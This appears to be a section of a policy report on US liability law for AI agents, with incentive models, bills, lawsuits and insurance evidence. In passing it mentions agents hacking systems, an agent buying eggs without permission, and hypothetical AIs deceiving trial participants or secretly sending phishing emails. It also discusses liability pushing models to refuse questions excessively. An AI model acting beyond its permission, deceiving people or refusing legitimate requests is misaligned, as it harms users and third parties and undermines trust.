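The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". That policy works only if liability law covers the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His article *Liability Could Rein In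 Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to the law.

After a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the act would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that it would do so by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to use reasonable safeguards.

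The bill would ease the problem of proving intent that arose with the Hugging Face intrusion. It could also apply to an agent like the one that allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system. It would not help the family in Accident A, because an agent that pays a forged invoice from its owner's account has not hacked anything.

Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, is broader. Stanciuc writes that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making lawsuits by third parties easier. The customer who lost a place in the fitness class is such a third party, unlike the household agent's own customers, who have a contract with the vendor.

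Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act fits the household agent better than either of these, though it is mainly about giving agents access to large online platforms. Warner circulated a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft would require a provider to register with the FTC, act as a prudent person would, and keep real-time records that the user can review. It would also bar contracts from waiving the provider's duties of loyalty and care.

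A family could argue that a prudent person checks with someone before sending money to an unfamiliar account. But the draft treats violations as unfair or deceptive acts, which usually means the FTC enforces the rule and the family cannot sue under it. The records might still be useful in an ordinary lawsuit.

### State laws that already let people sue

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, gives people a right to sue over companion chatbots. Humanoid Liability calls it the first right to sue for harm from AI chatbots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors to take breaks. A person injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

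The statute's coverage depends partly on what a system can do. A companion chatbot is a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" through humanlike conversation that can continue over time, and many general-purpose models can do that whatever their label. The statute exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity. The household agent's vendor would rely on that exception, but could lose it if a lonely customer talked to the agent every evening, because the agent might then no longer be used "only" for those purposes. SB 243 would not help in Accident C, because it does not regulate medical advice.

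Other state laws give injured people less. AB 316 bars companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, but it doesn't create a claim. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. Florida's attorney general wants legislation that would fine companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes and make them pay victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

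### Should following the rules protect a company?

American product liability law usually treats compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a product was not defective, but not as a complete defense. The AI LEAD Act keeps this approach and treats a product that violates an applicable safety rule as defective. Under a compliance shield, by contrast, a company that meets certain requirements cannot be liable, or is liable only for very bad conduct.

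Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sets out the argument for giving companies immunity in exchange for audits and transparency. An audit can find a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward. A company also cannot be sure what a jury will later call reasonable, so it may prefer to spend money on measures it knows will count toward immunity.

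OpenAI defended SB 3444 on similar grounds, telling Wired that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Its position may have shifted since. In a September 2026 essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief called for mandatory national safety rules but did not mention liability.

In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. NBC News reports that developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. Under the proposal, an accountant who relied on a bookkeeping agent might have to pay for its mistakes. The household agent's vendor would not be protected, because its customers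 are families.

Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Anat Lior and Weil made much the same criticism to Munis. Lior said that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Weil said the bill would give developers nearly total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

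SB 3444 would require only a published plan, with no mechanism for enforcing it. Some medical devices face a stronger requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state-law claims about its design and labeling. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for that kind of approval.

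Even a careful review can become outdated. If the household agent's vendor passed an audit in January and learned in May that its agent deletes the only copies of people's files, full immunity from liability would give it less reason to fix the defect before the next audit. Treating compliance as evidence avoids this problem, because a jury can give the January audit some weight and still consider how the vendor responded in May.

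### Should federal law override state law?

Federal pre-emption means a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Its supporters want companies to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" policy framework that would set one national AI standard and not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. States could still enforce their laws protecting children, consumers and public safety. OpenAI also wants national rules, but Lehane writes that states should keep acting until Congress does.

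California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office supports overriding it because it has no size threshold and so burdens startups and open-source developers along with the largest companies. The Great American AI Act would override laws that specifically regulate model development, but only for three years, so that Congress would have to revisit the issue.

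Durbin and Hawley would instead set a federal minimum and let states adopt stronger protections. The case for their approach is that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak national rule could replace better state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a related complaint from a safety group that the Great American AI Act does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

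For a family with a household agent, the most important question is whether a federal law displaces only state AI regulations or also ordinary tort and contract claims. Nearly every claim the family could bring under American law comes from state law, so if Congress overrode those claims without creating a federal one, the family could be left without a claim. The Great American AI Act avoids this by preserving state laws on the sale and use of AI products, as well as "remedies available under the common law, including product liability claims".

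That wording could still cause disputes. Suppose a state enacted the Future of Life Institute's product template, which lists pre-deployment testing among the factors for deciding whether a model is defective. A developer could argue that the new statute regulates how companies build models and is not part of the common law, which judges make. The state would reply that it had only clarified its product liability law. The Anthropic draft had a similar problem. It would have overridden some state laws, but the company conceded that the wording for doing so was "not precise enough".

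## Why might liability lead developers to build safer defaults, and why might it not?

Lawmakers want liability rules to compensate injured people and to make companies careful before anyone is hurt. In a simple economic model that the law professor Steven Shavell did much to develop, a company adds a precaution when it costs less than the liability the company expects to avoid. Whether this leads an AI vendor to change a default setting depends mostly on how much of the harm the vendor has to pay for.

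### A one-dollar precaution

Suppose a company spends x on precautions, an accident then has probability p(x), and each accident does harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. More spending makes accidents less likely, but each extra dollar usually lowers the probability by less than the one before, so the total is lowest at some level of spending.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics) compares the two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, the company bears the full social cost, x + p(x)h, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, the company will also choose that level if courts require it, because taking less care would make it liable. But courts can set the right level only if they know how much each precaution reduces the risk, which is hard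 to know for new software.

The confirmation step in the household agent costs the average user $1 a year in convenience and prevents $4 of expected harm. Suppose the vendor loses that $1 because customers will pay that much less for the product. If liability made the vendor pay for all the harm, the step would save it $4. If the vendor pays for only 20 percent, the step saves it $0.80, so it leaves the step out. The vendor adopts the step if it has to pay for more than 25 percent of the harm.

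That threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents, so less legal pressure is needed to make a better-targeted safeguard worthwhile. If asking only about new bank details cost 10 cents and prevented $2 of harm, it would pay for itself at any share above 5 percent. An unreliable safeguard prevents less harm, which raises the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before irreversible actions. If the household agent's confirmation step failed a quarter of the time, it would prevent only $3 of harm, and the threshold would rise to 33 percent.

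The 25 percent threshold is the same under negligence as under strict liability if a careless vendor pays only for the harm that the missing step would have prevented. Even when the vendor takes the step, $2 of harm remains, and the vendor pays for it under strict liability but not under negligence.

The liability rule affects what economists call the level of activity, meaning how much a company or person does something, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Shavell's 1980 article *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* uses driving as an example. Drivers who must pay for every pedestrian they hit will drive carefully and only when the trip is worth the risk. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent, although the extra distance puts more pedestrians in danger.

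The vendor faces a comparable decision when it chooses whether to offer a feature at all. Suppose that preparing tax returns would earn it $3 per household and cause $5 of harm through mistakes that neither customers nor the vendor can prevent. Under negligence, a careful vendor would add the feature because it would not be liable for the harm. Under strict liability, it would not add the feature if it had to pay the full $5, but it would if it had to pay only 20 percent of that, or $1.

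### What happens to the other 80 percent?

A vendor could easily end up paying for as little as 20 percent of the harm its agent causes. If the household agent causes $100 of harm, the law might offer no compensation for $40 of it, such as the sentimental value of lost letters. Contract terms might rule out recovery for half of the remaining $60. If families never trace a third of the remaining $30 to the agent, or decide that it is too little to sue over, the vendor pays $20. These figures are invented, but the families in Accidents A and B would face these obstacles.

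Legal costs, by contrast, strengthen the vendor's incentive to build safer defaults. According to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), getting a dollar to a victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar of legal expenses on average. The defendant pays some of those expenses. If the vendor spent 30 cents defending the claims on which it paid 80 cents, the confirmation step would save it $1.10, enough to justify the step's $1 cost.

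Bankruptcy limits liability too. A fault in the default settings can affect every customer at once, so a new kind of forged bill might cost 100,000 households a total of $10 million in a weekend. A vendor with $2 million in assets could pay at most a fifth of that. Losses beyond the first $2 million don't change what it pays.

The problem is worse for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The table shows what each would cost the developer under strict liability, ignoring damage to its reputation.

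| Safety program | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected payment by developer | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

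The comprehensive program is by far the best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, because a careful developer can avoid liability altogether. By his figures, this incentive works if courts require the advanced program, since the developer would rather spend $50 million and owe nothing than stay with the basic program at a total cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same $60 million, so it would do better to stay with the basic program and risk bankruptcy.

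Insurance can weaken or restore a vendor's incentive to build safer defaults. If the vendor pays the same premium whatever its default settings, the insurer bears the cost of leaving out a step that asks the user to confirm a payment. If the insurer charges less for agents that include this step, the vendor has a reason to add it before any accident happens. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. This would give a more cautious party a say in deployment, because a developer could not deploy its model without persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead.

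### Can customers demand safety themselves?

Polinsky and Shavell think the case for product liability is weak, especially for widely sold products. Companies already lose sales when they harm their customers, and many have to obey safety regulations. Injured people often have insurance. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that liability has improved safety much, so they question whether its benefits justify the legal expense.

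The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* explains that in a competitive market, the cost of making a product safer raises its price, so customers in effect buy an insurance policy with the product. They gain only if the improvement is worth more to them than the increase in price.

Even slight attention from buyers could lead the vendor to add a confirmation step to the household agent. If the vendor pays for 20 percent of the $4, families bear the other $3.20. Suppose they recognize only a tenth of that risk and will pay 32 cents more for an agent that asks first. Together with the 80 cents of liability, that makes the step worth $1.12 to the vendor, so the vendor adds it.

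However, a family comparing two agents may not notice the difference. It sees the confirmation requests every day, but not the forged bill that one of those requests would have stopped. In Accident C, the parent cares more about the child's safety than anyone else, but would not think to ask about medical advice when choosing paperwork software.

The argument about buyers fails when the injured person is not a customer. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that third parties cannot take their business elsewhere, so companies invest too little in protecting them. If the household agent emails a neighbor's medical letter to a stranger, the neighbor has no subscription to cancel. Regulation does not fill the gap either. Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers have no regulator like those that push car and chemical makers to test their products.

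Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Their argument against product liability is therefore strongest for a well-known agent whose failures often and visibly harm its customers, and much weaker for rare accidents and harm to strangers.

### Choosing what to advertise

A company that expects to be sued can change its advertising as well as its product. The household agent's vendor could narrow both its advertising and what the agent can do, for example by advertising it only for paperwork, blocking transfers to new accounts and refusing questions about doses. It could also narrow the advertising without changing the agent. Or it could avoid specific claims and advertise the agent as "an assistant for modern families".

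A company can easily market a general-purpose agent for a narrow use without restricting it to that use. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership's customer service chatbot, which the dealership had done little to restrict to that role, agreed to sell a user a Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the chatbot as little more than an unfiltered ChatGPT with minimal customization for selling cars.

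The rules in earlier sections reward different choices.

| Rule | Choice it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, judged by foreseeable use | Narrow the claim and the permissions | A label does not make other uses unforeseeable, but a blocked action cannot do harm |
| Duty to warn | Narrow the claim and the permissions | The vendor has fewer dangers to disclose |
| New York's implied warranty | Promote only uses that are safe | The product must be minimally safe for the uses the seller promotes |
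| Misrepresentation and express warranty | Keep claims vague | General praise is not a statement of fact |
| High-risk rules in the EU AI Act | Narrow the claim | The intended purpose depends partly on sales material |

Vague marketing loses sales, because a family that wants help with its bills would like to hear that the agent pays bills. Advertising that narrow use attracts the family, and it may also help the vendor argue that nobody should have relied on the agent for anything else. The vendor then has no reason to restrict the agent's permissions to that use unless it expects lawsuits over the agent's design or warnings to succeed often enough to matter.

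A vendor can also narrow the agent's permissions too far. In the earlier figures, uses outside paperwork gave the average user $37 of benefit a year and caused $1 of harm, so blocking them all would leave the family worse off. But suppose the vendor earns only 50 cents from these uses because it never advertised them. If it had to pay for the full $1 of harm, it would block them anyway. A rule that applied only to the worst uses, such as recommending doses, would preserve most of the $37.

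### When the rules apply only to the vendor

The developer and the vendor both affect how safe the agent is, and pressure on one can change what the other does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this as a game between a general-purpose developer and a domain specialist, who corresponds to the vendor. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to some level of safety, which the vendor can raise. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, and a safer product earns more revenue.

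In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to b₀ and the vendor raises it to b₁. If they split the revenue equally and all other constants are 1, their payoffs are:

- Developer: ½b₁ − b₀²
- Vendor: ½b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

With no regulation, the developer provides 0.25 of safety and the vendor adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. If a regulator requires the vendor's finished product to reach 0.49, the product becomes slightly less safe, even though it already exceeded that standard. The developer can now provide nothing, knowing that the vendor must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The vendor stays because its payoff, though almost zero, is still positive, and the developer's payoff rises.

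| Minimum safety required | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Vendor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the vendor only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the vendor | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A weaker requirement can reduce safety more than a stricter one. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety by almost a quarter from its original level of 0.50. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before. If it is 0.50 or higher, safety cannot fall below its original level.

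Requirements on both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, as in the last row. Promises alone would not achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the vendor would earn more by doing less than it promised, and the developer would expect that. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation, since it makes their partners do what they agreed to.

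The game models fixed safety minimums rather than damages, and it assumes buyers pay more for a safer product. But a negligence standard works somewhat like a minimum, and the American component rule often applies that standard to the vendor alone. If courts expected vendors to catch a model's mistakes but required little of the developer, the developer might put less effort into preventing them. A small vendor can add a confirmation step, but the developer is better able to retrain the model to recognize forged bills. The European directive reduces this danger by making the developer liable for defects in the model itself.

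### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

Weil wants strict liability for the harm that advanced AI systems do to other people, mainly because developers keep the profits from risky systems while others bear much of the risk. He thinks negligence law cannot correct this because courts consider too few of the choices that create risk. After a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI company followed established safety practices, even though the practices that matter most may not exist yet. Strict liability would give the company a reason to invent them.

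A company bankrupted by a catastrophe cannot pay for the harm, so Weil would make companies pay extra when a smaller accident reveals that they took the risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Suppose a jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

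The same idea could correct for ordinary harms that never reach court. If the household agent's vendor pays for only one-fifth of the harm, multiplying each award by five would restore the full $4 incentive to add the confirmation step. But courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve large multiples of the actual loss. Weil's award would be 200 times each participant's loss. He acknowledges both obstacles and says legislatures or state courts could change the rules. He also concedes that the method fails if a catastrophe happens without smaller accidents first.

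Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they collect only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it might make the model refuse far more often than is good for people. Under negligence, it would pay only if its decision to provide the information was unjustified.

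Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward developers for benefits they aren't paid for. Shavell (2018) also favors combining strict liability with subsidies, and would extend strict liability to common dangerous activities as well as unusual ones. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision whether to answer a particular question, because the developer would keep the money and still have a reason to refuse. This reply is good for a general assistant but weaker for the household agent, because a family loses little when paperwork software sends it to a pharmacist.

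On negligence, Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates what courts can do. He argues that they can find it negligent to release a model at all if the remaining risk is too great, and that a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued in its defense that it could not control its model. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defense against a claim of dangerously misaligned behavior. Weil also worries that claimants will be unable to prove that better testing would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often require less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless.

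Weil's case seems stronger when an agent harms a stranger in a way that no known precaution would have stopped. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill he helped design, would make the model developer liable if the behavior would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan's proposed inference of carelessness would let the victims' case reach a jury, but they would lose if the developer proved it had been careful.

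In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) offers another basis for strict liability by comparing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which stays dangerous however careful the crew is. He admits that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical harm rather than financial loss or data theft, so it would do little for the families in Accidents A and B. For them, the choice between strict liability and negligence matters less than the share of the loss the vendor bears. If that share is 20 percent, the vendor leaves out the confirmation step under either rule.

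### Reasons not to test

Liability can also discourage a company from testing its product. Ramakrishnan explains that test results may help claimants prove that the product caused their injury and that the company knew of the danger. Such knowledge can lead to punitive damages. A company can cite its testing as evidence of care, but it may decide that not testing will cost it less.

Whether a vendor saves money by not investigating a suspected fault depends on what it would do with the results. Suppose the vendor suspects that its agent deletes files it should keep. A repair would cost $3 per household and prevent $4 of harm, so it would be worth making. If the vendor never investigates, it expects to pay $0.80. If it investigates and does nothing, the test report might raise its expected payment to $2.40. If it investigates and repairs the fault, it spends $3, so not investigating is cheapest.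 With the $1 confirmation step, investigating would cost only 20 cents more than not investigating, before the cost of the test, and a little pressure from customers could outweigh that difference.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still increase what juries award. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become more dangerous to the developer, because the developer would have fewer defenses. A developer might even prefer to publish its model for download, because victims of a cyberattack could then find it harder to prove which model the attacker had used. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, its logs could identify the attacker's requests. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find it careless to publish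 the model, the riskier kind of release.

He suggests that legislatures could make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. They could also make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks and give outsiders the power to check. Weil accepts some direct regulation but would rely mainly on liability, because regulators would have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information than a jury has after an accident.

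Outsiders can sometimes test a product already on sale without the company's cooperation. Qu and colleagues tested commercial coding agents, and a consumer group could buy a subscription to the household agent and ask it to tidy a folder of test files. Once the group published the results, the vendor could no longer use ignorance as a defense. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that the company has not released.

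## What does the evidence show about liability and safer design?

In the simple economic model, a vendor adds a safeguard once it has to pay for a large enough share of the harm. Economists have looked for such effects in other industries, with mixed results. These results are hard to interpret partly because the studies measured different things, such as accidents, patents and research spending, and none of these directly shows whether a company replaced a dangerous design with a safer one.

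### Small aircraft

Liability expenses for American makers of small planes rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which exempted manufacturers from most product liability claims over a plane once it was 18 years old.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff as a natural experiment. When a plane turned 18, its owner largely lost the chance to sue the manufacturer, although the plane itself had not changed. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent. They attribute the drop to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Evidence on how pilots and owners behaved was consistent with this explanation.

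This finding has little to do with design, though it appears to count against liability. Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so only the owners could respond to the change. By contrast, the household agent's vendor can alter every copy of its product overnight. A pilot can also do far more to prevent a crash than a sleeping family can do to stop an agent from paying a forged bill.

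*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90 percent fall in sales of new small planes to rising liability costs. Owners kept flying old planes instead, and the paper estimates that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. A recession or a glut of used planes could also have reduced sales, so the estimate depends on how much of the fall was due to liability.

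Old AI agents need not become more dangerous in this way, because vendors can update them. The homebuilt planes are a better warning, because if liability made the household agent expensive, some families would connect a free model to their bank account, with no confirmation step and no company to sue.

### Implants and research budgets

DuPont, which supplied Teflon for jaw implants, won in court when it was sued over them, but by then it had stopped supplying the implant maker. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared how innovation changed in the affected fields and in other fields after the suppliers' legal risk surged. They found a large drop in new implant technology but no significant effect on the suppliers' patenting of polymers.

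A model developer could respond as DuPont did, by forbidding vendors to connect its model to payment accounts instead of making the model better at recognizing forged bills. But it would have more to lose than DuPont, which earned a few cents per implant. The study also doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off, because a patent count is lower by the same amount whether the implant nobody invented would have been dangerous or useful.

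Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, come closer to measuring design. They studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning what they sold.

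Still, a bigger research budget doesn't guarantee a safer product, and inventive companies may attract more lawsuits. The study also gives no way to tell whether an AI vendor today faces moderate or very high liability.

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability improves safety because studies have not found a significant benefit. Liability may have no effect on safety, or researchers may have had trouble detecting one. Goldberg and Zipursky defend product liability in their reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). Much of the disagreement is about whether supporters must prove a safety benefit to justify liability's expense or critics must show that companies would be just as careful without it. The studies don't establish either claim.

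An article in Regulation (2012) raises the concern that courts biased against novel risks would discourage new products that are safer than the ones they replace but dangerous in unfamiliar ways. Nobody sues a parent who pays a forged bill by hand. If the household agent paid fewer forged bills than parents do, lawsuits that drove it off the market would increase families' losses.

### What AI companies changed

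There is no comparable statistical study of AI products, but the dates of lawsuits and product changes are public.

| Lawsuit or incident | Product change | Type of change | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Garcia sues Character Technologies | October 2024: pop-ups directing users to crisis help | Warning | National press coverage |
| December 2024: Texas families sue Character Technologies | December 2024: separate model for teenagers | Default | Texas investigation |
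| September 2025: more families sue Character Technologies | October 2025: announces an end to open-ended chat for minors | Default | Federal inquiry, new California law, Senate bill |
| August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | September 2025: parental controls | Optional setting | Letter from 44 attorneys general |
| The same suit, and others from November 2025 | January 2026: age prediction | Default | Federal inquiry, state laws |
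| None closely connected | October 2025: OpenAI's rule on medical and legal advice | Terms of use | Professional licensing laws |
| April 2026: PocketOS loses its database, no known suit | April 2026: Railway delays deletions requested by software | Default | Angry customer, press coverage |

Character.AI took the strongest measure on the list. It stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters. They could then create only one-time stories or videos, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company announced the change a year after Garcia sued and five months after Judge Conway let her case proceed, but it cited news reports and questions from regulators. California had enacted its companion chatbot law about two weeks before the announcement, and the day before it,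 two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called its steps "more conservative than our peers". If that is right, it is modest evidence that the lawsuits mattered, because competitors faced many of the same regulators and reporters but fewer lawsuits from grieving families. The change may also have cost the company fairly little, since only about 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts were registered to minors, though some minors presumably lied about their age.

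OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and released them before the end of September 2025. The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls and age verification, which is better evidence that the suit prompted the change than the timing alone. However, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit, which could also explain the change. Both probably contributed. A lawsuit can also influence a company through press coverage, since reporters rely on complaints for their stories.

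The controls became available only when a parent and a teenager linked their accounts, and a parent who thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool had little reason to do so. Age prediction is closer to a safer default because OpenAI's software applies restrictions when it estimates that a user is under 18, without waiting for a parent. It will misjudge some people, but it protects teenagers whose parents have never opened the settings.

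Health and legal advice is the clearest case of a company adding a disclaimer instead of changing its product's default behavior. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical or legal advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. When social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer health or legal questions, OpenAI replied that the model's behavior had not changed. In January 2026, it introduced ChatGPT Health, which invites users to connect their medical records.

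Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found in 2025 that about 1 percent of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer, down from about 26 percent in 2022. Scott Winters sued over ChatGPT's medical advice only in July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether litigation will change the answers. The evidence so far gives the parents in Accident C little reassurance.

Railway's case suggests that a company may change a default without being sued. A business customer like PocketOS can publicize the damage and take its monthly payments to another provider. Families whose agents delete a few scanned certificates have much less influence, and each may think the deletion was an isolated mistake.

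A list like this also exaggerates the effect of lawsuits, because companies announce improvements but rarely announce that they decided to do nothing. To estimate how often litigation leads to a safer default, a researcher would have to start from all the suits, including those that changed nothing. Most of the entries are about conversations with teenagers. Only the Railway case involves an agent that deleted something, and none involves an agent that paid the wrong person.

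### What insurers did

Insurers could make companies pay for the risk of a lawsuit through annual premiums, but in 2025 many were trying to avoid covering that risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

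Insurers worry most that many customers will suffer the same loss at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses. A fault in a widely used model could cause that many losses, since hundreds of vendors may have built products on that model.

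When insurers exclude an AI agent's mistakes from coverage, a vendor with large assets has to pay for those mistakes itself, which gives it more reason to add a confirmation step. A vendor too poor to pay for a widespread failure has much less incentive to do so, and the injured families lose the insurer that might have paid them.

Other insurers began to offer cover that depends on how well an AI product works. In 2025 Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, started selling policies that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Under such an arrangement, the household agent's vendor might have to show that the agent asks before sending money to a new account.

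There is not yet good public evidence that audited agents cause fewer accidents. A vendor might buy insurance mainly because its business customers require a certificate. An auditor that wants to keep its clients has some reason to be lenient, but it also has a reason to be strict if it insures those clients and has to pay the claims. Families rarely ask to see a vendor's insurance, so household agents may be among the last to be covered.

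### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It partly blamed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company's accounts do not support the conclusion that lawsuits destroyed it.

From January to August 2026, Character.ai spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company would therefore have lost money even if it had employed no staff and nobody had sued it. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

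A company that is running out of money is hard to deter. By August this one was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so a judgment that might arrive in 2028 mattered less than next month's computing bill. It had also cut costs by adapting openly available models instead of building its own. It is unknown whether that made the characters less safe, but a company short of money has a strong reason to choose the cheaper model and skip some testing.

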